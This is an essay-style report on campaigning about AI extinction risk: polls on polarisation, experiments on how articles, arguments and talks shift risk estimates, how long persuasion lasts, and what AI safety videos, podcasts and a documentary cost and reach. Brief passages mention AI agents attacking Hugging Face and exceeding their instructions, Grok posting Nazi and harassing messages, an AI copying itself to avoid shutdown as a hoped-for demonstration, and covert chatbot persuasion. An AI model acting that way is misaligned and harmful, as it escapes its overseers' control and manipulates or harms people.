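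AI may therefore be a partisan issue in some respects but not others. Calls to keep it under human control appeal to both sides, but calls based on environmental damage could divide them. This complicates the advice to start with familiar harms, because environmental harm was the most effective subject in Social Change Lab's British trial but might be more divisive with an American audience.

None of these polls shows that campaigners caused the gap. Trump has opposed slowing AI down, and 67% of Americans disapproved of his handling of AI in the poll Ortutay and Sanders reported. Liberals may have become more worried because Trump is not, or because they reacted differently from conservatives to news about AI agents. Conservative concern hardly changed, whereas a backlash against the campaigns might have reduced it. This is only weak evidence that there was no backlash, because conservative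 concern might have risen without the campaigns.

Words can also become associated with a political party. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* says that officials in the Trump administration came to dislike the word "safety" because they associated it with AI ethics, although many would listen to the extinction argument once someone had a chance to explain it. In the comments on Rethink Priorities' 2023 study, one person thought the extinction statement sounded right-wing because it left out climate change, while another replied that including climate change would have annoyed people on both sides. Neither had any data. A campaign could test both wordings on Democrats and Republicans separately before printing one.

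### Which objections survive

The weakest objection is that people who hear about extinction stop caring about present harms. Three large experiments found no consistent sign of this. They didn't test whether the topic draws away budgets and media attention, so critics can still argue that it does. The objection that the warnings rest on weak grounds is a good reason not to present guesses as measurements, but the possible loss is too large for it to justify silence. It remains uncertain whether fear leads to fatalism. The objection about polarisation has the most support from recent American data, though the cause is unclear. It applies more to national campaigns with famous backers than to someone talking to a friend who votes differently.

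## Do arguments, articles and talks change what people believe?

The first disagreement is over what happens when someone like Ruth, the retired nurse, hears that AI could cause extinction. Campaigners for the plain message expect her to take the danger more seriously. Trippenbach and colleagues expect the message to get her attention and then put her off. Karnofsky expects her to remember the alarming part and forget the reasoning. Four studies have measured how people's views change after an article, a video, a short argument or a talk. In two, the average estimate of the risk rose by six or seven percentage points, but in another it hardly changed, and one version of the message made people less worried.

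### News articles and videos

In 2023, Alexia Georgiadis published one of the earliest studies of this question, which she ran for the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit that tries to raise awareness of existential risks. In December 2022, just after ChatGPT came out, she recruited 500 American and Dutch adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys. She divided them into ten groups of 50, and each group read one article or watched one video about AI and extinction. Before and after, participants ranked the events they thought could end humanity within a century and estimated the chance that AI would do it.

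The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos raised it more than articles did, by 4.8 points on average. In the ranking, 40% of participants moved AI up or added it to their list, and this share ranged from 26% to 64% depending on the item.

The ranking mostly measures awareness, because anyone who has just watched a video about AI killing everyone can add AI to a list. The percentage is a better measure of concern, but every group saw something about AI, so there was no comparison group. Participants answered both sets of questions in one sitting, so the news can't explain the change. But they could easily guess what answer the researcher hoped for, and people who estimate the same thing twice often give different numbers by chance. Georgiadis made this problem worse by counting everyone who moved up as a success and grouping those who moved down with those who hadn't moved. Nobody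 checked whether the change lasted.

In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory repeated the study with 350 Americans and seven new items. Average estimates rose by about 4 to 11 points. The biggest rise came from an article by Yudkowsky in *Time*, and one of the two smallest came from another *Time* article, so the outlet's reputation can't be the whole explanation. With 50 people per item, some of the gap is probably due to chance. The audience was also changing quickly, with the share of people who listed AI before seeing anything rising from 6.9% in December to 12.3% in April.

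### Eleven short arguments

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (2024) describes a less encouraging result. About 570 Americans, in four rounds, estimated the chance that very advanced AI would make humanity go extinct or lose much of its power. They then read one of eleven short arguments, rated how compelling it was, and gave a new estimate. One of the eleven was a dummy, which was introduced as an argument that AI might threaten humanity but argued only that AI might contribute a lot to making music.

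In the main round, with 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same. If the arguments had no effect and people who changed their answer were equally likely to raise or lower it, a gap at least this large between the two groups would appear about 6% of the time. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 points.

The dummy argument was third worst at raising estimates, yet participants rated it the third most compelling. One participant rated a real argument four out of five and then cut their estimate from 26% to zero. How people rate an argument is evidently a poor guide to whether it has changed their minds, which is another reason to be cautious about the message ranking by Trippenbach and colleagues.

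The quality of an argument can still matter. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI tried to talk people out of a conspiracy theory they believed. In one version of the experiment, belief fell by about 10 points from around 82 out of 100. The AI was far less persuasive when researchers told it to avoid evidence and reasoned rebuttals, but asking it to be brief, which cut its replies by about half, reduced its persuasiveness only slightly. Those conversations dealt with each person's own reasons and with claims that people can check, whereas a paragraph about superintelligence does neither.

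The argument from expert opinion did worst in the AI Impacts survey, although campaigners often use it. Its text gave 5% as an example of the chance that experts assign to extinction, while participants' initial estimates averaged 24%, with a median of 11%. A reader of the survey suggested that many participants may therefore have lowered their estimates towards the experts' figure. Arguments about familiar human processes getting out of control, such as dangerous tools or change that comes too fast, did best. But only about 45 participants read each argument, so the ranking could easily change if the survey were repeated.

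In the first round, AI Impacts printed counterarguments under each argument. Of the 40 people who took part, 21 lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 kept them the same. In two later rounds without the counterarguments, estimates rose overall. The 21-to-7 split in the first round is too lopsided to put down easily to chance, but AI Impacts didn't randomly assign who saw the counterarguments, and it describes the whole project as small and scrappy.

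### Fear against hope

Critics of campaigns that warn of extinction suspect that fear makes people give up. Around 2023–24, an Oxford master's student who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum as Johanna tested fearful and hopeful messages by randomly assigning 1,200 Americans to four groups. Three groups each read a different article explaining that AI was advancing fast and could cause a catastrophe if someone misused it or people lost control of it. One article dealt only with the dangers, another emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope. The fourth group, used for comparison, read none of them.

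The fearful article raised perceived risk the most, followed by the mixed one and then the hopeful one. Among people who read the fearful article, 9% rated existential risk from AI as extremely high, compared with 2% of the comparison group, and the share who rated it extremely low was a third of the comparison group's. Readers found the fearful article less credible than the others, which seems to have limited its effect.

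All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Support was highest after the hopeful article, though the differences between the three could be due to chance. The hopeful article did more to convince readers that regulation would work, and people who believed this were more likely to want it. People who felt more afraid were also more supportive. The fearful article had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause in some AI development.

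The fearful and hopeful articles both made people somewhat more likely to say they would look for more information and start a conversation about AI risk in the next six months. If fear made people shut the subject out, the fearful article should have made them less likely to say this. But Johanna asked them right after they had read the article, and saying you will do something takes no effort. Someone could intend to talk about AI when asked and still be avoiding the subject a month later.

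The study used only one article for each emotion, so any other difference between the articles might explain the results. Assigning the articles at random also doesn't rule out that anxious people both feel more fear and want more regulation, whatever they read. Johanna advises caution too, because she tested many things without firm hypotheses and struggled to choose the right statistical methods.

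Based on these results, it is still sensible for Ruth's friend to tell the story by saying plainly what frightens her and then explaining what a regulator could do about it. Engagious used a similar order in its script, which described future dangers and then specific government measures.

### A talk at Harvard

In March 2026 Nate Soares spoke for 13 minutes to about 180 people at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then interviewed him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments and questions collected from colleagues and from people in AI safety. The audience asked questions for the last 13 minutes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the matched, anonymous answers of 89 people who completed the same survey before and after the event.

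On average, those people put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power at 50.5% before the event and 56.9% after it. Twenty-nine of them went up, 6 went down and 54 stayed put. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%. People who had heard less about the subject moved more:

| Familiarity before the talk | People | Moved up | Same | Moved down | Average change |
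|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

Nine of the 15 relative newcomers raised their estimates, and the other six didn't change theirs. If each of the nine had been equally likely to go up or down, the chance of all nine going up would be 1 in 512. The newcomers had started with estimates similar to everyone else's, so they didn't have more room to rise. Only two of the self-described experts changed their estimates, too few to establish that talks like this make experts less worried. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have given more weight to points such as whether training on human writing helps an AI understand human values.

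Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event. People who learned a lot from the talk might have decided that they had known little before it, which would by itself produce some of the pattern in the table. The study also had no comparison group, and Soares helped write the book, gave the talk and co-wrote the paper. The people in the audience had chosen to attend and were already far more worried than most people, so we can learn little from the result about people who would never have come.

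### Why the results differ so much

Three of the studies asked for a percentage, but they asked about different things:

| Study | What people estimated | Average before | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential Risk Observatory | The chance that AI causes human extinction within a century | 13.5% | +6.8 points |
| AI Impacts | The chance of extinction or a substantial loss of human power, if humanity develops very advanced AI | 24% | +1.3 points |
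| Kestin and Soares | The chance of extinction or a permanent, severe loss of human power, if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded | 50.5% | +6.4 points |

The difference between 13.5% and 50.5% doesn't show that the public became four times as worried between 2022 and 2026. The same person could give a low answer to Georgiadis and a high one at Harvard without changing their mind, for example if they think that advanced AI is unlikely to arrive this century, that governments will restrain the companies, or that people are more likely to lose power than to die out.

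The answer format also affects the results. Participants in the AI Impacts survey gave much lower estimates when they chose from buttons showing ranges, perhaps because buttons for "less than 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem normal. Those who used a slider changed their answers more often in both directions, partly because it is hard to set a slider to the same position twice. At Harvard, people chose from seven ranges, and the middle ones were 20 points wide, so a person who went from 59% to 61% would count as having moved by 20 points. Twenty-three more people moved up than down. If those 23 had each moved up by one middle range, the average would have risen by 23 × 20 ÷ 89 = 5.2 points, which is most of the change that Kestin and Soares reported.

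Asking people how much their views have changed is even more misleading, because someone who was already very worried may say "more concerned" just to agree with the article. Wilson relied on this question in his pilot, and 20 of his 100 participants were friends or relatives.

Better-designed studies find smaller effects, but they still find some. Hoes and Gilardi, and also Johanna, used comparison groups and found an increase in concern. Their results are the best evidence that reading about the danger can raise concern.

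A newer experiment provides less evidence than its size suggests. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned Americans to different reading packets between January and May 2026 and analysed 815 responses. Ninety-seven people had read three articles about catastrophic risks and other major harms. Afterwards, they had a less positive view of AI's effect on society and less confidence that testing could make AI systems safe. The results on whether humans might lose control were inconclusive, possibly because the questions before and after were different. Hou and colleagues compared these readers only with their own earlier answers, so this part of the experiment was a pre/post study. The other packets described AI neutrally, some in language that attributes human qualities to it and some without. That difference had little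 or no immediate effect, so a campaigner probably doesn't need to worry about whether to write that an AI "thinks".

Counterarguments seem to have lowered estimates in the AI Impacts survey, yet people at Harvard heard several and still became more worried. The obvious difference is that Soares was there to answer them. A reader of the survey similarly suggested giving a reply with each counterargument. Nobody has directly tested whether replies make the difference. But leaving the objections out is a poor way to help Ruth understand the issue, and she will probably hear them from someone else.

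Finally, the audiences differed. Only about 7% of the participants in December 2022 listed AI as a possible cause of extinction before they saw any material, so the argument was probably new to most of them. By September 2026, extinction from AI had entered the mainstream conversation, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). If newcomers change their views most, as they did at Harvard, the same article should have less effect now because fewer readers are new to the argument.

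### How long a change of mind lasts

These four studies all measured opinion straight after the message. The Existential Risk Observatory noted that about half of such an effect tended to persist in earlier research. More recent experiments on other topics suggest that much less remains after several months.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), people discussed political issues with an AI that tried to persuade them, and researchers questioned them again a month later. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with skilled human persuaders, then recontacted 2,782 of the people they had tried to persuade 5 to 10 months later. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested covert persuasion in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026). In a pilot with 4,423 people,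 when social media came up, a chatbot either argued that it is good for mental health or gave a balanced account.

| Source of persuasion | Effect at the time | Effect later | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation with an AI about politics | about 10 points | about 4 points after a month | 36–42% |
| Chatbot defending social media | 0.17 standard deviations | 0.10 after three weeks | 59% |
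| | | 0.03 after nine weeks | 18%, and possibly none |
| AI persuader | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5–10 months | 14% |
| Skilled human persuader | 7.3 points | 0.4 points after 5–10 months | 5%, and possibly none |

If the 6.8-point rise in Georgiadis's study was entirely real and faded at the same rate, about 2.7 points (40%) would remain after a month and about one point (14%) after most of a year. These are rough guesses, because people may remember a claim about human extinction better than an argument about a tax.

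Some changes do last. In *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects* (2017), the political scientist Alexander Coppock describes an earlier experiment in which people read a news story for or against regulating hog farms. The two groups differed by 24.1 percentage points at first and 25.2 points three weeks later. Coppock hypothesizes that a message's effect fades quickly if it only reminds people of something they already know, and lasts longer if it gives them a new reason or new information.

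If Coppock is right, telling people that developers can't check an AI's goals could have a lasting effect on those who learn it for the first time, but only a brief effect on those who already knew it and are being reminded. A cinema film that mentions extinction without explaining it would mostly remind people, so its effect should fade fast.

Repeating a message helps its effect last, but only for a while. *Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion* reports an experiment on climate change with 2,588 people. After a week, 32% of the effect of a single message remained, compared with 83% of the effect of three messages. But three messages didn't persuade people more strongly than one, and after eight weeks their advantage had gone, with only 6–8% of people still persuaded in either case. A campaigner who wants someone to write to their representative should therefore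 ask soon after speaking to them, and a friend who wants to keep them interested will have to bring the subject up again.

### Months of debate between informed people

A few minutes of reading changes people's beliefs only slightly, and more time may not change them further. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, gave people far longer and found even less change.

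In 2022 the institute brought together 169 people to forecast threats to humanity. Some were experts on those threats and others were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting contests. They debated for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments. Karger et al. (2023), in *Forecasting existential risks*, report that the participants exchanged millions of words but their views hardly converged, and that they disagreed most about AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people may look for evidence that confirms what they already believe when they won't find out for decades whether they were right.

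The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with 22 people, half of them sceptical about existential risk from AI and half concerned. They spent eight weeks reading, talking and looking for the source of their disagreement (Forecasting Research Institute, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*). The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31. The sceptics' median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said the arguments were not the reason for the change. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues later published the study in a journal as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

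Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the result. Both expected AI to outperform people at most mental work by 2100, but they disagreed about what would follow. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the fact that cleverer species, including humans, have often wiped out less clever ones. The groups' estimates of the chance that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years were much closer, with medians of 30% and 40%.

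One reader of the results thought that an argument that doesn't change good forecasters' minds probably isn't strong enough to justify much alarm. The forecasters' later record makes this less convincing. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave an average probability of only 9.7% to the progress that AI then made on four tests, while experts gave 24.6%. But people's accuracy on short-term questions, including those about AI, had no clear relationship to their views on extinction, so the superforecasters' underestimate of AI progress doesn't show that they were wrong about the risk of extinction.

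Unlike Ruth, these participants already had firm opinions and had heard most of the arguments, and the second project deliberately recruited people who disagreed. Such projects also often end without a clear change of mind. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that, among researchers who had joined similar collaborations on other subjects, about 34% said their beliefs had changed, 24% said they had not, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. The two studies therefore suggest that it is hard to argue a well-informed sceptic into agreement, but they don't contradict the finding that newcomers can be persuaded.

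Theoretical arguments seldom persuaded the sceptics, but they said they would respond to real demonstrations, such as METR or a similar group finding an AI that could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face demonstrated agents exceeding their instructions, but it did not demonstrate that ability. Even before the attack, well-informed people had begun to expect AI to have a larger impact. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that between summer 2025 and spring 2026, superforecasters raised their average forecast of AI's impact by 2040 from 7.50 to 7.89 on a ten-level scale, on which electricity is at level 8. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, while the public's barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25. The scale measures how much AI will matter rather than how dangerous it will be, so a superforecaster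 could have raised their forecast without becoming more afraid of extinction.

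## What videos and podcasts reach, and at what cost

If a message's effect fades within months, campaigners need to reach people cheaply enough to do it again. Online video looks promising because one recording can reach millions of people, and its makers can see on YouTube how long people watched. Funders have started to compare channels by how much attention each dollar buys, but the value of a minute of attention is much harder to estimate.

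### A formula for attention

Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, made the first public attempt at such a comparison. They start from the viewer minute, which is one minute of a video watched by one person, and adjust it for quality:

Quality-adjusted viewer minutes = views × length × share watched × audience quality × fidelity × alignment of message.

The first three terms give ordinary viewer minutes. Audience quality is 1 for a random person in the world, and higher for people with more money, influence or relevant talent. Fidelity measures how well the video conveys an important idea, compared with an average video by Robert Miles, who has explained AI safety on YouTube for about ten years. Alignment of message ranges from 1, for exactly what the funder wants people to hear, to −1, for the opposite.

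If 50,000 people click on a 12-minute video and watch a third of it on average, it gets 50,000 × 12 × ⅓ = 200,000 viewer minutes. If a funder sets audience quality at 4, fidelity at 0.5 and alignment at 0.75, the adjusted total is 200,000 × 4 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 300,000. At a cost of $2,000, the video would get 150 adjusted minutes per dollar.

Abramovitch and Chen counted the makers' time as a cost even when nobody paid for it, and subtracted income from advertising and sponsors. They estimated that good channels deliver 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar. For comparison, a dollar would buy about 10 minutes of viewing if you paid people the world's average wage to watch, and about 8 if you bought a Super Bowl advertisement.

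In their ranking, the best value came from two channels that earn money, AI Species and the podcast *Cognitive Revolution*, and from well-produced videos of 5 to 30 minutes. Long podcasts and very short clips did worse. Rational Animations, which makes animated explainers, had the most views but ranked eighth because it spent about $4.4 million, more than all the others combined. *Doom Debates*, a podcast whose host argues with guests about extinction from AI, ranked third from last.

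The order changes a great deal with the measure. Michael Dickens, a commenter, used the same data to rank the channels by views per dollar, ignoring how long people watched:

| Channel | What it makes | Views per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Michaël Trazzi's TikTok account | Short clips, mostly from interviews | 217 |
| AI in Context | Cinematic videos by 80,000 Hours | 36 |
| AI Species | Explainers | 35 |
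| Future of Life Institute | A podcast and short films | 35 |
| *Cognitive Revolution* | A podcast | 23 |
| The AI Risk Network | Podcasts, including John Sherman's *For Humanity* | 8 |
| Robert Miles | Explainers | 7 |
| The Inside View | Trazzi's long interviews | 7 |
| Rational Animations | Animated explainers | 5 |
| *Doom Debates* | A debate podcast | 1 |

### Disputes about the numbers

Some of the figures were wrong or at least contested. Trazzi pointed out that the Future of Life Institute's 17 million views included popular films about nuclear war and autonomous weapons, while its podcast had only about a million. By that count, the podcast got about 2 views per dollar instead of 35. He also said that viewers of his most-viewed podcasts watched 12% of the episode on average, whereas Abramovitch and Chen assumed 33% for channels that hadn't sent them data.

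Abramovitch had credited Miles with about 32 million viewer minutes for $1 million. Miles also objected, saying that he had received only about $300,000 in grants and that his videos had about 144 million minutes, counting those he made for Computerphile, a popular computing channel. His figures give 480 minutes per dollar instead of 32. Chen explained that the $1 million was meant to include years of unpaid work, which is reasonable, but with the extra minutes the result would still be 144 minutes per dollar.

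Another complaint was that some podcasts get their views by paying YouTube to promote their episodes. Trazzi suggested looking for videos with suspiciously few likes, such as 50 likes on 20,000 views. Abramovitch answered that the total cost already includes promotion, so the channel gets no unfair advantage. But counting the cost doesn't show how interested the viewers are. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, said he would be "pretty shocked" if people who see a paid advertisement were as interested as those who chose the video.

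The quality weights are harder to defend. Miles's audience got a weight of 12 and Rational Animations's got 4, largely because everyone Abramovitch asked to name an AI safety creator mentioned Miles first, and three people said they worked in the field because of him. Trazzi thought this was simply because Miles was there first. Abramovitch also noted that average income in the United States is about seven times the world average, which might justify counting an American viewer as seven people. Weighting viewers in these ways makes some sense for a funder looking for researchers or donors, but not for a campaign that wants voters to put AI near the top of their concerns, because Ruth, the retired nurse, has as many votes as a programmer.

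The last weight, alignment of message, depends on questions that campaigners disagree about. Someone who wants superintelligence banned might score a video calling for a ban at 1. Karnofsky, who worries that crude messages make people want to win the race, might score it much lower. Abramovitch and Chen knew this, and published a spreadsheet where readers could enter their own weights.

Adding up minutes also assumes that the hundredth minute is worth as much as the first. Jeff Kaufman, another commenter, would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than 4 million watch an hour-long one, although the second produces more viewer minutes (240 million against 200 million). Abramovitch leaned toward longer videos, asking when anyone had ever acted on one of less than a minute. They may have different goals, since two minutes is enough to make people aware of a risk but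 understanding it takes longer.

The most basic problem with the formula is that it doesn't count anything viewers do. One commenter compared it to counting the mosquito nets a charity hands out instead of the cases of malaria it prevents. As an example of what a better measure might look like, Trazzi cited a video by the channel Siliconversations that was devoted entirely to asking viewers to email their representatives. It led to about 2,000 emails from 80,000 views, or one for every 40 views. A collaboration between ControlAI and Rational Animations reached far more people, and would probably have scored higher on viewer minutes, but it produced fewer emails. Trazzi thinks this was because the video was mainly about AI risk and left the request to a link.

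The Existential Risk Observatory instead tried to estimate how many people had changed their minds. Its founder multiplied the estimated audience of its newspaper and magazine articles by the share of its survey participants who had changed their minds, about 22% after allowing for some of the effect to fade, and got 1.8 million. He admitted that the audience figures, mostly based on circulation, may be too high. The true number is probably much smaller, because many people who buy a newspaper never read a given article, whereas the survey participants were paid to read it.

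### Two videos by 80,000 Hours

The most detailed accounts come from the channel AI in Context. In December 2025, 80,000 Hours (2025) published the costs and results of the channel's first two long videos. The first, released that summer, retells the *AI 2027* scenario. The second covers a 2025 incident in which Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, posted Nazi and sexually harassing messages and called itself "MechaHitler".

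| | *AI 2027* video | MechaHitler video |
|---|---|---|
| Direct costs | about $50,000 | about $64,000 |
| Total, including staff time | about $160,000 | about $174,000 |
| Views | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Hours watched | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| Average share watched | 29% | 35% |
| New subscribers | about 197,000 | about 50,000 |
| Cost per hour watched | $0.11 | $0.42 |

The first video cost $0.11 per hour watched ($160,000 ÷ 1,400,000 hours). For the second, 80,000 Hours gives $0.39, slightly less than its own totals imply. An average view of the first video lasted about nine and a half minutes.

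An hour of watching may be worth much less than an hour of reading, though. People who read the 80,000 Hours website are often looking for a career that does good, and are paying attention. Most YouTube viewers are not looking for one and may be cooking dinner. On the other hand, they would probably never have found the website. 80,000 Hours therefore guesses that an hour of video is worth somewhere between 1/3 and 1/300 of an hour of reading. The cost of the equivalent of one reading hour is then between

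$0.114 × 3 = $0.34 and $0.114 × 300 = $34.

For the second video, the range is about $1.25 to $125. 80,000 Hours says that even with the harshest discount, the cost compares well with other programmes it considers worthwhile. But the top of the range is a hundred times the bottom, so it mainly shows how uncertain the estimate is. The discount also reflects the organisation's main aim of changing people's careers. A campaigner who wants to warn ordinary voters might value an hour with someone who knew nothing about the danger more than an hour with a reader who was already convinced.

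The makers credit the first video's success to a producer from the film industry, a host who used to act and knows the subject well, a strong opening, an emotional ending and a story that made people want to know what happened next. They also advertised it in a newsletter that went to 500,000 people. They also say that repeatedly changing the title and thumbnail, the small picture that people click on, was "crucial". According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI in Context approaches thumbnails*, each video gets dozens of thumbnails, most of them made after its release.

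They can't tell which of these mattered. The topic probably did, because the BBC World Service and a smaller YouTuber also had unusual success with videos about *AI 2027*. Hank Green, a well-known science presenter, told his followers to watch the MechaHitler video twice, with no noticeable effect on its views. The makers suggest that this video did worse because a new channel's second release is less exciting, its ending was less moving, and people shared it less. Links from outside YouTube brought 4% of the first video's traffic and 1.1% of the second's.

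The results count slightly against the advice to start with a real incident, since the video about a speculative future reached three times as many people as the one about a real event. But two videos are weak evidence, and the speculative one had been out for three months longer. Viewers also watched a larger share of the video about the real event, which kept gaining views and had passed three million by the time of 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* for late 2025.

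The *AI 2027* video received 97% positive ratings, though some commenters called it speculative or alarmist. A like doesn't show whether someone understood or accepted the argument. 80,000 Hours says that it lacks good data on who is watching and whether the videos change behaviour, and that it isn't sure what to ask viewers to do next. When a researcher from an animal charity asked 80,000 Hours how it would judge success, it said it had not settled on a final measure.

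A creator could find out more by sending the video to half of the people who ask to join a mailing list, sending it to the other half a month later, and giving both halves a short quiz in between. In a comment on Abramovitch and Chen's analysis, Martin Percy, who makes interactive films, wrote that creators can also ask viewers questions during a video. In his workshop film about AI, the share of participants who rated AI as important as the evolution of humans rose from about 10% to about 40%. He had no comparison group, but he did learn what his audience believed.

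### Starting, joining and recommending podcasts

Podcast audiences are harder to compare. Most podcast apps don't publicly show how many people played an episode, and the host of *Cognitive Revolution* told Abramovitch that he gets more engagement from audio than from YouTube. Estimates based on YouTube alone therefore underrate podcasts. Trazzi's figure of 12% is also better than it sounds, because 12% of a two-hour episode is about 14 minutes, longer than the average view of the *AI 2027* video.

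Starting a show is the most demanding option. The *80,000 Hours Podcast*, one of the best known on AI risk, was growing to a team of ten in early 2026. *Cognitive Revolution* cost an estimated $750,000 over two years, including the host's time, but earned about $500,000 from sponsors and advertising. Abramovitch and Chen subtract income from costs, which makes the show look three times as cost-effective. By their method, a show that broke even would cost nothing per minute, however few people listened. That makes sense for a donor, who only has to cover the gap, but the full cost is more relevant to someone thinking of starting a podcast.

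Liron Shapira, who hosts *Doom Debates*, objected that the ranking undervalues young shows such as his, which he hopes will become a major influence on the debate about AI. He pointed out that Nvidia would have looked like a bad investment in its first year. His objection is fair for shows that do grow, but most new shows don't grow as Nvidia did, and, as another commenter noted, a list of existing channels already leaves out the ones that gave up. Chen gave a better defence of small shows, using Shapira's interview with Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Even if few people watched, the interview put an influential person's views on record and gave him a reason to think them through.

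*Being a guest* takes much less work. Suppose a local history podcast with 2,000 listeners invites a librarian who has learned about AI risk. If the audience listens for half an hour on average, the librarian gets 1,000 hours of attention from a day's preparation. The listeners trust the host and probably didn't come to hear about AI, so many of them will be new to the argument. At Harvard, newcomers changed their views most.

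*Suggesting guests* requires no expertise. A listener can write to the host of a show about parenting, farming or faith, name a person who speaks well about AI, and explain in two sentences why that audience would care. One commenter on Abramovitch and Chen's analysis suspected that persuading established creators to cover the subject may be cheaper than building a channel, but gave no figures. Suggesting guests could matter most on large general shows. Abramovitch and Chen debated including Dwarkesh Patel, whose listeners include heads of state and billionaires, but left him out because few of his episodes are about AI safety. One episode on a show like his might reach more powerful people than a specialist podcast does in a year.

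*Recommending an episode* is the easiest option, and the hard part is choosing one that suits the listener. An engineer might enjoy the 80,000 Hours interview from late 2026 with Paul Christiano, who used to lead safety at the US government's AI agency and expects AI progress to speed up sharply in the next two years. Someone who isn't sure they like long interviews could sample 80,000 Hours' *2025 Highlight-o-thon* (2025), which has one short extract from each of the year's episodes. A recommendation works better if the person making it says which ten minutes to listen to and asks about them afterwards.

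### *The AI Doc*

The biggest film on the subject so far is *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*. Its co-director Daniel Roher, who won an Oscar for *Navalny*, was about to become a father and wanted to know what kind of world his child would live in. He first interviews people who fear extinction. After his wife tells him to find some hope, he interviews optimists. In Johanna's experiment, an article with a similar order raised perceived risk less than a purely frightening one, but readers found it more credible.

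The film had a small audience in cinemas. It opened in 786 American theatres on 27 March 2026 and took $1.27 million in two weeks, according to The Numbers' *The AI Doc* (2026). At an assumed $12 a ticket, that is about 106,000 people. If they all watched the full 104 minutes, the total was about 184,000 hours, roughly an eighth of the total for the *AI 2027* video. Cinemas sold an average of about 70 tickets each over the three-day opening weekend.

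Streaming has probably brought *The AI Doc* many more viewers. The film reached Peacock in May and Netflix in September. Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026), an announcement by a non-profit whose founders appear in the film, said that "hundreds of millions of people" could now see it conveniently, which describes access rather than viewing. The Futon Critic's *Netflix Top 10* (2026) shows that the film was not among Netflix's ten most popular English-language films on 21–27 September, when the tenth had 2.5 million views. The film could therefore have had a few thousand views that week or a million.

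Some critics think those viewers learned the wrong things. The linguist Emily Bender, who gave an interview for the film, and Decca Muldowney called it "a vehicle for hype of the doomer-booster variety" (Muldowney and Bender, *A tale of two "AI" documentaries*, 2026). On this view, the pessimists and the optimists both exaggerate what AI can do, so hearing from both doesn't give a balanced picture. Techdirt's *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* objected that the film makes its most extreme pessimists seem more reasonable than they are. Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology hopes a shared fear can slow the race. He told Democracy Now!, in *The AI Doc* (2026), that competitors will behave differently once they fear an outcome where everyone loses more than they fear losing to each other. This is close to Karnofsky's caution frame.

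Nobody appears to have published a study of whether the film changed its viewers' beliefs or behaviour. Concern about AI rose during 2026, but national polls can't separate any effect of the film from any effect of the attack by AI agents on Hugging Face, which happened between the film's cinema release and its arrival on Netflix.

For an ordinary person, the film may be most useful as a reason to bring people together. A mathematics professor at Dartmouth College saw it, thought it would start a good discussion, and helped organise a screening followed by a panel from several departments. Dartmouth's *AI's Future Depends on Today's Choices* (2026) describes the event as well attended. The Center for Humane Technology offers a free discussion guide, which would also work for a screening at home. Organisers of a public event should check first whether they need a licence to show the film.

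A shorter option is *AI Gone Wild*, a 27-minute Netflix documentary from October 2026 about the Hugging Face attack. According to *New Instadoc Depicts AI Agents' Unprecedented Hugging Face Cyberattack* (Pozirekides, 2026), it includes interviews with Hugging Face's chief executive and one of the METR investigators. Ruth could watch it with a friend and have most of the evening left to talk.

### What a beginner can expect

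Someone starting with a phone and no money will probably have a small audience, perhaps for a long time. Even 80,000 Hours, which had a professional crew and a huge newsletter, expected only 15,000 to 50,000 views for its first video. One commenter on Abramovitch and Chen's analysis said that starting is "incredibly hard" because beginners have to learn how YouTube recommends videos, how to write an engaging script and where to find a good editor.

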